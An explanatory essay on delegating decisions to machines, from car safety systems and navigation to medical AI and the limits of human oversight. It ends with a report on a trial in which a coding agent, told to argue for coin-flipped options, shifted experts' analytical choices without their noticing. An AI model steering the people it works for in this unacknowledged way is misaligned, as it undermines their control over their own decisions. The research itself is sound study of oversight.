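A collision warning leaves the driver to decide whether to brake, while automatic emergency braking acts if the driver hasn't. Comparing crash rates gives a rough idea of how much automatic braking adds. MarketBeat (2022) reported a research partnership's finding that cars with only the warning had 16% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither system, while cars with both had 49% fewer. For rear crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

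Some of that difference may come from the cars and their owners, since nobody assigned the features at random. But the gap is large, and an obvious reason is that a warning helps only if the driver hears it, understands it and brakes in time.

The braking has also improved. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, estimated that it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, by PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the largest reduction in the newest cars.

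The benefit to pedestrians is smaller, or at least less certain. MITRE found only a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an earlier IIHS figure of 27% for pedestrian crashes, and adds that the systems work less well at night and vary a lot between models.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from model years 2015–2023. Cars with automatic front braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the fullest bundle, whose additions included pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse, had 39% fewer. Because the fuller bundles came on newer cars with better versions of the older features,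 the study can't separate the effect of each feature. Injury claims were 21% lower with the fullest bundle, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the study, neither an alert for tired or distracted drivers nor a display of traffic signs, including speed limits, had a clear effect. The sign display may have had no benefit, or its benefit may have been too small to detect because few of the cars had it.

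Carmakers and buyers in the European Union no longer decide whether a new car has emergency braking. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires it in new cars and vans, along with a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane. Drivers must be able to override both systems. They can switch them off only one at a time, through a sequence of actions, and both come back on whenever the car starts. Since 7 July 2026, emergency braking on all new cars has also had to detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

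Lawmakers decided what happens if the driver does nothing and how much effort it takes to change that. A driver who dislikes automatic braking can turn it off, but has to do so again on every trip.

### What speed assistance does outside the village

The same regulation is less strict about speed assistance. The system must also switch back on each time the car starts, but the regulation doesn't require a sequence of actions to turn it off. The regulator decided that every new car would have speed assistance, but carmakers choose its form and drivers decide whether to obey it.

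The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets detailed rules for the car's part in this small decision. If a car holds a steady 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a light must flash within a second and a half, and a sound or vibration must follow after three seconds. At 52 or 53 km/h, the car may wait up to six seconds before the sound. The sound may last no more than five seconds, "in order to minimise driver annoyance". A driver who ignores it can continue at 65 km/h without hearing it again until something resets the warning, such as a lower limit or slowing to below the current one.

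A car that controls its own speed must begin to cut power within a second and a half of detecting that it is over the limit. The driver must be able to override this without pushing the accelerator all the way to the floor. After an override, the system does not intervene again until, for example, the car drops back to the limit or the driver releases the pedal for more than six seconds.

The car coming into the village at 80 km/h shows how mild this is. The system has up to two seconds after the sign to register the new limit and another second and a half to react, in which time the car can travel about 78 metres. The rules also cap its deceleration at 3 metres per second per second, so slowing to 50 km/h takes at least another 50 metres. A fully compliant car could be nearly 130 metres past the sign before it reached the limit, even if it slowed as hard as the rules allow, so a driver who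 wants to enter the village at 50 still has to brake.

The European rules also require the car to identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, and at least 80% on each type of road. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tried three cars on real roads and also measured how often they were right when the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reported that an MG ZS was correct for 91.3% of the distance, enough to pass, but for only 74.3% of the changes. A BMW i5 scored 98.4% and 90.3%. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph.

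Both ways of counting are accurate. If a car misses the limit in three villages, each 300 metres long, on a 20-kilometre drive with ten changes of limit, it is right for 95.5% of the distance and 70% of the changes. A car can score well by distance by knowing the limit on long stretches where it stays the same and the driver needs no help. Thatcham's measure seems closer to what a driver wants to know.

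Vehicle makers must report how much of the time drivers keep speed assistance on and how often they override it. National authorities pass the totals to the Commission every six months for two years, starting in July 2024. This is close to the review Kuflik asked for, except that a regulator carries it out and the driver never sees the result.

### Which features drivers switch off

Drivers can answer for themselves by pressing the off button, and the answers vary a great deal by feature.

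IIHS researchers looked at nearly 2,400 cars brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, D.C. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (IIHS, 2024) reports that front crash prevention was on in 96% of them, though drivers can't turn it off in many recent designs. Lane systems were on in 87%, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of the cars that had them, but audible ones in only 14%.

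The two speed warnings give the same advice, so drivers were presumably rejecting the noise more than the advice. The rise in use of lane systems supports this, because makers replaced many of the beeps with vibrations in the seat or wheel. But they also moved the off switch from a button into a settings menu, and systems with the control in a menu were more likely to be on. The rise therefore reflects both a better product and a switch that is harder to find, and a regulator can't separate the two by looking at the usage rate.

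British drivers seem less content. The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off at least one of five main assistance features at least some of the time. The figure was 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane keeping and 34% for emergency braking. Most of those who turned off speed assistance felt they didn't need it. Half of those who turned off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One driver, aged 75, said her car gave the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80 and tugged at the wheel when she steered around parked cars.

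In a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, 59% didn't use their assistance systems continuously, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). In an Australian survey of similar size, only 20% of respondents had turned features off, and 41% of those said they didn't trust the technology to work correctly, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*.

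These numbers aren't directly comparable because the American researchers checked the settings of parked cars, while the surveys asked people about their habits. Someone who turns off lane keeping twice a year on a narrow lane counts as "some of the time". Still, drivers seem most willing to put up with a feature that stays silent until it is needed. They are least patient with one that is often wrong or that warns them about something they did on purpose.

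### Lane centring

Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Together with adaptive cruise control, it makes a Level 2 system, which the industry calls partial automation. The driver turns it on, usually on a motorway, and is supposed to watch the road throughout. Supervising the system is duller than driving, and many people come to trust it too much.

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, even though it holds the lane and keeps its distance. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding adaptive cruise control and lane centring brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, claims were 13% lower with warning and braking, and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control as well. Partial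 automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Police records at first suggested that partial automation prevented more crashes than warning and braking alone. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower for Nissan Rogues with warning and braking than for Rogues with no such features, and 62% lower for those with partial automation. But the advantage was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use lane centring and where it often doesn't work. It was also greatest in the dark. A likely reason, based on Nissan's marketing material, is that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights.

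Neither data source showed whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were five to eleven years old when IIHS published the results. Newer systems may do better. PARTS reports significant reductions in relevant injury crashes for cars with lane centring. The headlights are a reason to be careful with that result too, since cars with lane centring usually have other good equipment.

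On 31 March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios. John Havens, who led an engineering body's programme on AI ethics, had told Conn in 2017 that the most dangerous thing was to tell people to sit there because the system works 99% of the time.

Cars also respond differently when the driver takes back some control. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* notes that the Ford and Nissan systems it studied stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, while those from General Motors and Tesla stopped centring the car. A driver who steers over a little to give a cyclist more room therefore keeps the steering assistance in the Ford but has to take over all the steering in the Tesla.

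Automatic braking, a Level 0 feature, has clear benefits, while the benefits of partial automation at Level 2 are doubtful, so more automation doesn't always bring stronger evidence of benefit. Automatic braking takes over for a second when the driver has probably failed, whereas partial automation takes over for an hour and relies on the driver to notice when it fails.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to supervise it. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car chooses the route and drives.

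Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The bottom row of the table comes from an independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported the study's rates.

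| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

In absolute terms, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault, where the human estimate is about 1,020.

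The human crash rate is the hard part of the comparison. Until June 2025, self-driving car companies had to report even very minor bumps to the federal government, and they still report more fully than ordinary drivers, who leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for this. It also adjusts for the streets its cars use most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. As a result, the injury rate it uses for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both adjustments are reasonable, but someone outside the company should check them because Waymo chose the benchmark for its own cars.

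In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies would or might have been reported. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

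That method rests on judgment, though at least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed those where they didn't. Even if they had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human one. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they found an injury crash rate 81% lower than the human one, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

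The results varied by city, however. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often, since a careful car can't do much about the driver behind it.

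We can be fairly confident that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. But that average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so the figures don't show that the cars crash less than a sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic braking. Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo's results also don't show how safe its competitors are, and those companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

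With self-driving cars, the choice to hand over the driving is also spread among more people. Waymo decides where to operate, officials allow it, and the passenger decides to book, but a cyclist in the next lane chose none of this. When people have reversed such a handover, they have stopped a whole programme at once. Uber's test programme ended after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

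### How a map chooses a route

Route planners took over a different decision, which way to go, and drew far less attention from regulators. A route planner represents the road network as a graph, which is a set of points, mostly junctions, joined by stretches of road called edges. Each edge has a weight, such as the minutes it takes to drive, and the program looks for the path from start to destination with the lowest total weight.

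Suppose a driver wants to get from home to work. One road leads to junction A, where a motorway begins, and another leads to junction B, which is on a slower but more direct road. A short link runs from A to B.

| Stretch of road | Minutes | Litres of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Home to A | 4 | 0.3 |
| Home to B | 7 | 0.4 |
| A to B | 2 | 0.2 |
| A to work (motorway) | 14 | 1.5 |
| B to work (direct road) | 13 | 0.9 |

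A standard method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, always continues the search from the nearest point it hasn't yet searched from. Here A is 4 minutes away and B is 7, so it searches from A first. Going via A, work is 18 minutes away and B is 6 minutes away instead of 7. It then searches from B and finds a 19-minute route to work, so the motorway is the fastest route, at 18 minutes.

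If the search minimizes fuel instead, reaching A uses 0.3 litres and reaching B uses 0.4. The whole trip to work uses 1.8 litres through A and 1.3 through B, and the link from A to B doesn't help. The search now picks the direct road, which takes 20 minutes and saves half a litre, even though the roads, the car, the destination and the search method haven't changed.

A provider can also combine the two objectives by deciding how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth. The best route is the motorway if that value is below 2.5 minutes per litre, and the direct road if it is above 10. In between, the best route goes from home to A, across the link to B and on to work, although it is not the best under either objective alone. The driver usually never sees the value the provider has chosen.

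Real route planners handle millions of edges, do much of the calculation in advance, and update the edge weights as traffic changes. But as in the example, the user picks the destination, and the provider picks the objective and what the app does if the user expresses no preference.

In 2021, Google Maps in the United States began to select the route with the lowest estimated fuel use by default when it would arrive at about the same time as the fastest one. Drivers could still choose the faster route or turn the preference off. This was a mild use of power with a public benefit, but it set priorities for a great many drivers, most of whom never asked for a change. Google also decided how close the arrival times had to be to count as "about the same."

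Rerouting shifts more of the decision to the program, because it comes after the driver has agreed to a route. When a jam raises the expected travel time on one stretch of road, the program searches again and finds a better route. If the app switches unless the driver objects, this is action by exception, and the driver has to respond while busy with the road. The driver can easily ignore the new instruction, but judging it is harder without being able to see the jam that prompted it.

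### People and bridges missing from the map

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small town near the George Washington Bridge into New York. When the approach to the bridge was jammed, navigation apps sent drivers through the town's residential streets. In 2018 Leonia closed dozens of those streets to non-residents at rush hour, and a judge struck the rule down later that year.

The apps were doing what their users wanted. If 400 drivers save three minutes each, they save 20 hours in total. But when the apps chose routes, they didn't account for the resident who couldn't back out of the driveway. Drivers could refuse the detour with a tap, but the people who lived along it had no setting to change. A town can alter the roads themselves. Speed humps, for example, add travel time to a street, and the apps then send fewer drivers along it.

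Navigation apps have also been blamed for deaths. In 2022 a man in North Carolina died when his car went off a bridge that had collapsed about nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that people had told the company about the collapse. In 2024 three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from an incomplete bridge, reportedly while they were following a navigation app.

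In both cases the graph apparently contained an edge that no longer matched the real road. A shortest-path search can't detect such an error, so even when it works correctly, it can return a route across a bridge that isn't there. Maps weren't the only safeguard to fail, since the highway patrol found no barriers or warning signs at the North Carolina bridge. Route planning is nearly always one of the most harmless decisions to hand over because a driver can turn round, but these drivers couldn't.

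### Does following directions weaken memory?

A driver can take back the choice of route at any time by closing the app, but that authority would be much less useful to a driver who could no longer find the way without the app. Losing the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over is called deskilling.

In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned people's brains as they navigated a film simulation of Soho in London. When people had to find their own way, activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, rose and fell with the number of streets they could take next, but it didn't when they followed directions. This fits the idea that people following directions don't work out the alternatives. It doesn't show that following directions causes lasting damage.

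In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a longer-term effect. They asked regular drivers how much they had used GPS, then tested them in virtual environments without it. Heavier users had worse spatial memory. They retested a small part of the group three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

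People who get lost easily may use navigation more, which could explain the results. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, because heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse. The follow-up also makes it less likely, since it measured change within the same people. But the follow-up group was small, and nobody assigned drivers to use navigation or go without. Something else, such as a new job or declining health, could have changed both how people travelled and how well they remembered. The evidence on Nissan's headlights has the same kind of problem. A trial lasting a year or more, with half the drivers randomly assigned to find their own way on familiar trips, would provide much better evidence.

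People probably learn less about a place when they follow directions through it, but it is not yet clear whether doing so for years weakens their ability to learn new places. People who care about the skill can practise it by turning the directions off on trips where being late doesn't matter.

### Asking the map where to go

Through all of this, the user kept the destination, the choice that Conn thought most people would not want to give the car.

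AI assistants have also begun to take over part of this decision, though less dramatically than she imagined. In late 2025 Google started building its Gemini assistant into Google Maps navigation. A driver can ask aloud for somewhere cheap to eat near the route that suits a particular diet, ask about parking, and then tell the assistant to go there. The driver still makes the final decision, so this is action by consent.

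But the assistant has found the restaurants and chosen the two or three that fit in a spoken answer. A driver travelling at 100 km/h hears those names and accepts one, without seeing the other restaurants that a map would show.

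## Does keeping a person in charge improve the decision?

The driver who hears a few restaurant names and accepts one keeps the final say, but won't necessarily get a better dinner. People may want a human to approve a decision whatever the results, for example so that somebody is accountable for it. But more often they want a person in charge because they expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test that expectation by comparing the decisions made by a person alone, a machine alone, and a person with a machine.

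Most studies compare only two of the three options: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. A hospital that tests its doctors with and without an AI system learns whether the system helps them. To learn whether the doctors improve on the system's decisions, it would also have to test the system alone.

### Clinicians and formulas

By the 1950s, psychologists were comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. They had both predict the same thing, such as which patients would recover or which prisoners would reoffend, and checked which was right more often. Grove and colleagues pooled these studies in 2000 and found that the formulas were somewhat more accurate on average. In many studies the two did about equally well, and clinicians were clearly better in only a small share. Most of the formulas just added up a few weighted facts, but they were consistent, whereas a clinician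 may judge the same facts differently when tired.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments that had measured people, AI systems and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, even though each could cover for the other's mistakes. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

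One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when a machine gets it wrong. Someone who is worse than the machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right, and a person improves on a machine only by fixing more errors than they introduce. This is a problem for relying on a person as a safeguard, because people mostly want to hand over the decisions that machines make better.

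### Mammograms, polyps and difficult cases

The best evidence for having a person work with a machine comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the other group, a program decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

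*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists using an AI program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a better test is how many cancers are found between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) gives the trial's final results: 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with the program. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same. The trial did not measure deaths.

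Radiologists made every diagnosis in this trial, but the program decided how much human attention each woman's mammogram got. That is a substantial decision to hand over, and handing it over probably accounts for most of the saved work.

The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by the program alone, so its results can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, pooled studies of programs reading alone. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, a typical program rated the one with cancer as more suspicious about 89% of the time. In a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly fall between 73% and 96%, so a clinic can't tell from the average whether a program's performance there would be excellent or mediocre.

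Machines work alone in some clinics. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that checks people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist looking at the images. Among 900 people, it caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

In colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel while software marks possible growths on the screen. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. The additional adenomas were mostly small.

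Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases to diagnose and randomly gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most hospitals would choose to have physicians use the model, but in this trial that arrangement lost nearly all of the model's advantage over physicians working without it. The trial used only six cases, and the score for GPT-4 alone came from a secondary analysis.

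Later results for physicians working with language models are a little better. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies of physicians working with and without language models, and Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) gives the average benefit as 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with a model would do better than about 59% of physicians without one. Most of the studies used simulated cases or were preprints.

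Machines working alone have improved quickly. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases. It got 83% of them right, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds here, giving a doctor the final say now lowers accuracy on such cases more than it did with GPT-4. But the test was a simulation. Real patients forget symptoms, play them down or mention them only as they leave, so a doctor may contribute more with real patients than in a test.

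Sánchez suggests why software helps doctors more with polyps than with diagnostic puzzles. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on a screen by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the results well.

### Insulin, one step at a time

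Most of these studies compare having a machine's help with not having it. Insulin treatment is more informative about degrees of control, because engineers automated it in stages and researchers ran randomised trials at each stage.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can cause confusion, a seizure or, rarely, death within hours. Too much insulin is most dangerous at night, when the person who should notice the problem is asleep.

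| Device | What it does when glucose falls at night | If the patient sleeps through the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor with an alarm | Sounds the alarm | Insulin continues as before |
| Pump that suspends itself | Sounds the alarm, then stops the insulin | Insulin stops for up to two hours |
| Pump that doses automatically | Reduces insulin as glucose falls, and increases it as glucose rises | The pump keeps adjusting |

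Beck and colleagues (2017) tested the first step with 158 adults who injected their insulin. Those who got a glucose sensor spent a median of 43 minutes a day with low glucose, against 80 minutes for those who kept testing blood from a finger. The sensor gave people information but left decisions about insulin to them, and they used the information well enough to roughly halve their time with low glucose.

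For the second step, Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) recruited 247 people who were prone to low glucose at night. All of them used a pump and a sensor, and about half had a pump that could also stop insulin on its own. That group had about a third fewer episodes at night, and their average glucose over three months was no worse. This is action by exception, and the exception was chosen carefully. The pump could only withhold insulin, for two hours at most, so a mistaken suspension would raise the patient's glucose for a while, whereas a mistaken dose could have endangered a sleeping person.

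Brown and colleagues (2019) then tested a pump that both raised and lowered the dose. Over six months, the 112 people who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. Another 56 people, with a sensor and an ordinary pump, stayed at 59%. The difference comes to about two and a half extra hours a day. One person in the automatic group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. No dosing program can fix failed tubing, so the patient has to notice it.

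These trials had different participants and measured different things, so their results don't form a single curve. But at every step so far, giving the machine more control over dosing has helped.

The patient still has a lot to decide. With most automatic pumps, patients estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and enter it before eating, because injected insulin works too slowly if it is given only after glucose rises. They also enter upcoming exercise, treat low glucose with sugar, and change the tubing, and they can turn the automation off. Russell and colleagues (2022) tested a pump that needs much less input. It is set up with only the patient's body weight, and for each meal the patient indicates only whether it is the usual size, larger or smaller. Average glucose improved more than with the patients' usual care, which for many already included some automation.

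Petrovski and colleagues (2023) tested how much the patient's remaining input helps. They randomly assigned 34 teenagers with the same automatic insulin pump either to count carbohydrates exactly or to announce meals with preset amounts. The teenagers who counted spent about 80% of the time in the target blood sugar range, compared with about 73% for the others. The trial was small, and many teenagers might accept seven percentage points less time in range if they never had to count again.

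A patient with an automated insulin pump helps by telling it that lunch is coming, which the pump can't detect. Checking the pump's arithmetic every five minutes would add very little. "Keeping a person in charge" therefore covers two different jobs, supplying what the machine lacks and watching it for mistakes, and people do the first much better than the second.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

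In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person to take over when the automation fails. As the automation improves, failures become rarer and stranger, and the person has less recent practice. Bainbridge also noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

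In "Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether an operator could judge if a machine's decisions are acceptable when the machine is making them because the operator's own judgment wasn't good enough. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote.

Later researchers added automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. It affects experts as well as novices, and it tends to get worse when people have other work to do. It is partly reasonable, because someone who has checked a machine 500 times and found no errors has good evidence that it is reliable, and will naturally turn to other work.

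People need time to regain their attention. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who took over from an automated car needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

Wrong advice from a machine can make people much less accurate, even at work they are trained to do. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products are wrong far less often, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so we can't assume the drop would be as large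 in a clinic.

A machine can also mislead by not reacting. In another small study, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In a third experiment, on 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who got faulty advice from a language model still reasoned worse than those who got good advice. The experiment had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

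When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to an AI or a human expert, the physicians' decisions worsened about as much either way. The problem may therefore have more to do with taking advice than with machines.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments that varied the level of automation and measured performance both when the machine worked and when it failed. More automation improved routine performance and reduced the person's workload, but it worsened performance when the machine failed. Performance during failures deteriorated most sharply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do, the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described.

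The step from organizing information to recommending a choice is one of the few places on the scale where something changes abruptly. This gives designers a usable rule. If a person is supposed to step in when the machine fails, the machine should sort and highlight the information but leave the choice open. Software that marks polyps follows this rule, while a language model that names the disease does not.

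### Can a machine be too good to need watching?

Some specialists in human factors, the branch of psychology that studies people working with machines, doubt that training can cure complacency and have been moving, somewhat reluctantly, towards a different solution. They argue that complacency stops mattering once the machine is reliable enough. Nobody needs to supervise an automatic gearbox, for example. The dangerous machines are reliable enough that people stop checking them but not reliable enough to be left alone. In these specialists' view, people making high-stakes decisions should generally avoid a tool that leaves them only monitoring it, unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a competent expert.

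The GPT-4 trial supports this argument surprisingly strongly. A physician who simply copied GPT-4's answers would have scored about 92%, while the physicians who used their own judgment scored 76%. If anything, they relied on GPT-4 too little. Waymo's taxis also fit the argument, since they have no driver who could become complacent.

It is hard to know when a machine has become reliable enough, because complacent users are badly placed to find out. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before independent researchers evaluated it. They found that across 38,455 hospital stays it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a program's accuracy across thousands.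 Somebody outside the daily work should measure that accuracy, in a role much like the background oversight that Kuflik wanted.

A machine can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical spending well, and its designers had treated spending as a measure of illness. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients. Checking its predictions for errors would not have revealed this flaw. In a simulation that ranked patients by illness instead, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

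Complacency stops mattering for some machines, provided that someone else keeps measuring their performance and measures the right thing. This doesn't apply to decisions that have no right answer to measure against.

### Fifty experts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who give work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind that article, tested the assumption with a randomised trial.

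The study recruited 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advice service for farmers. They had to estimate how much good the service did, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists four choices the expert made along the way, each with two defensible options. The expert could measure a farm's output by the hectare or by what it cost to run the farm, and could choose between two statistical methods for comparing farms. The expert could also assess the service for all members or only those enrolled, and could count every farm equally or give big producers more weight. For each choice and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide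 which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, never falsify data, and switch positions if the data clearly pointed the other way. The experts didn't know about the coin flips or the agent's rules.

On the four analytical choices, the experts agreed with the agent's coin-flip recommendations 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Some of them had no opinion until the agent offered one. But when experts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Neither research experience nor education reliably protected them.

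The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An expert could resist the agent's opinion about the recommendation and still be led to it by the earlier choices.

Afterwards, most of the experts accurately remembered what they had chosen, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager reading those answers would have had little reason to suspect that a coin toss had determined most of the analysis.

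The trial has limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, which a company's agent might not do. The trial used only one task, with invented data, and the experts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Even an agent with no instructions to take sides isn't neutral. When the researchers ran one, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who all used it might therefore agree with one another and take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

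The experts made no mistake by following the agent, because both options were defensible every time. Its help may well have improved their work. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the experts' own judgment counted for little in the analyses done with the AI. They kept the right to decide, but much of the actual influence over their decisions had moved to the agent.

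### Losing the skill to step in

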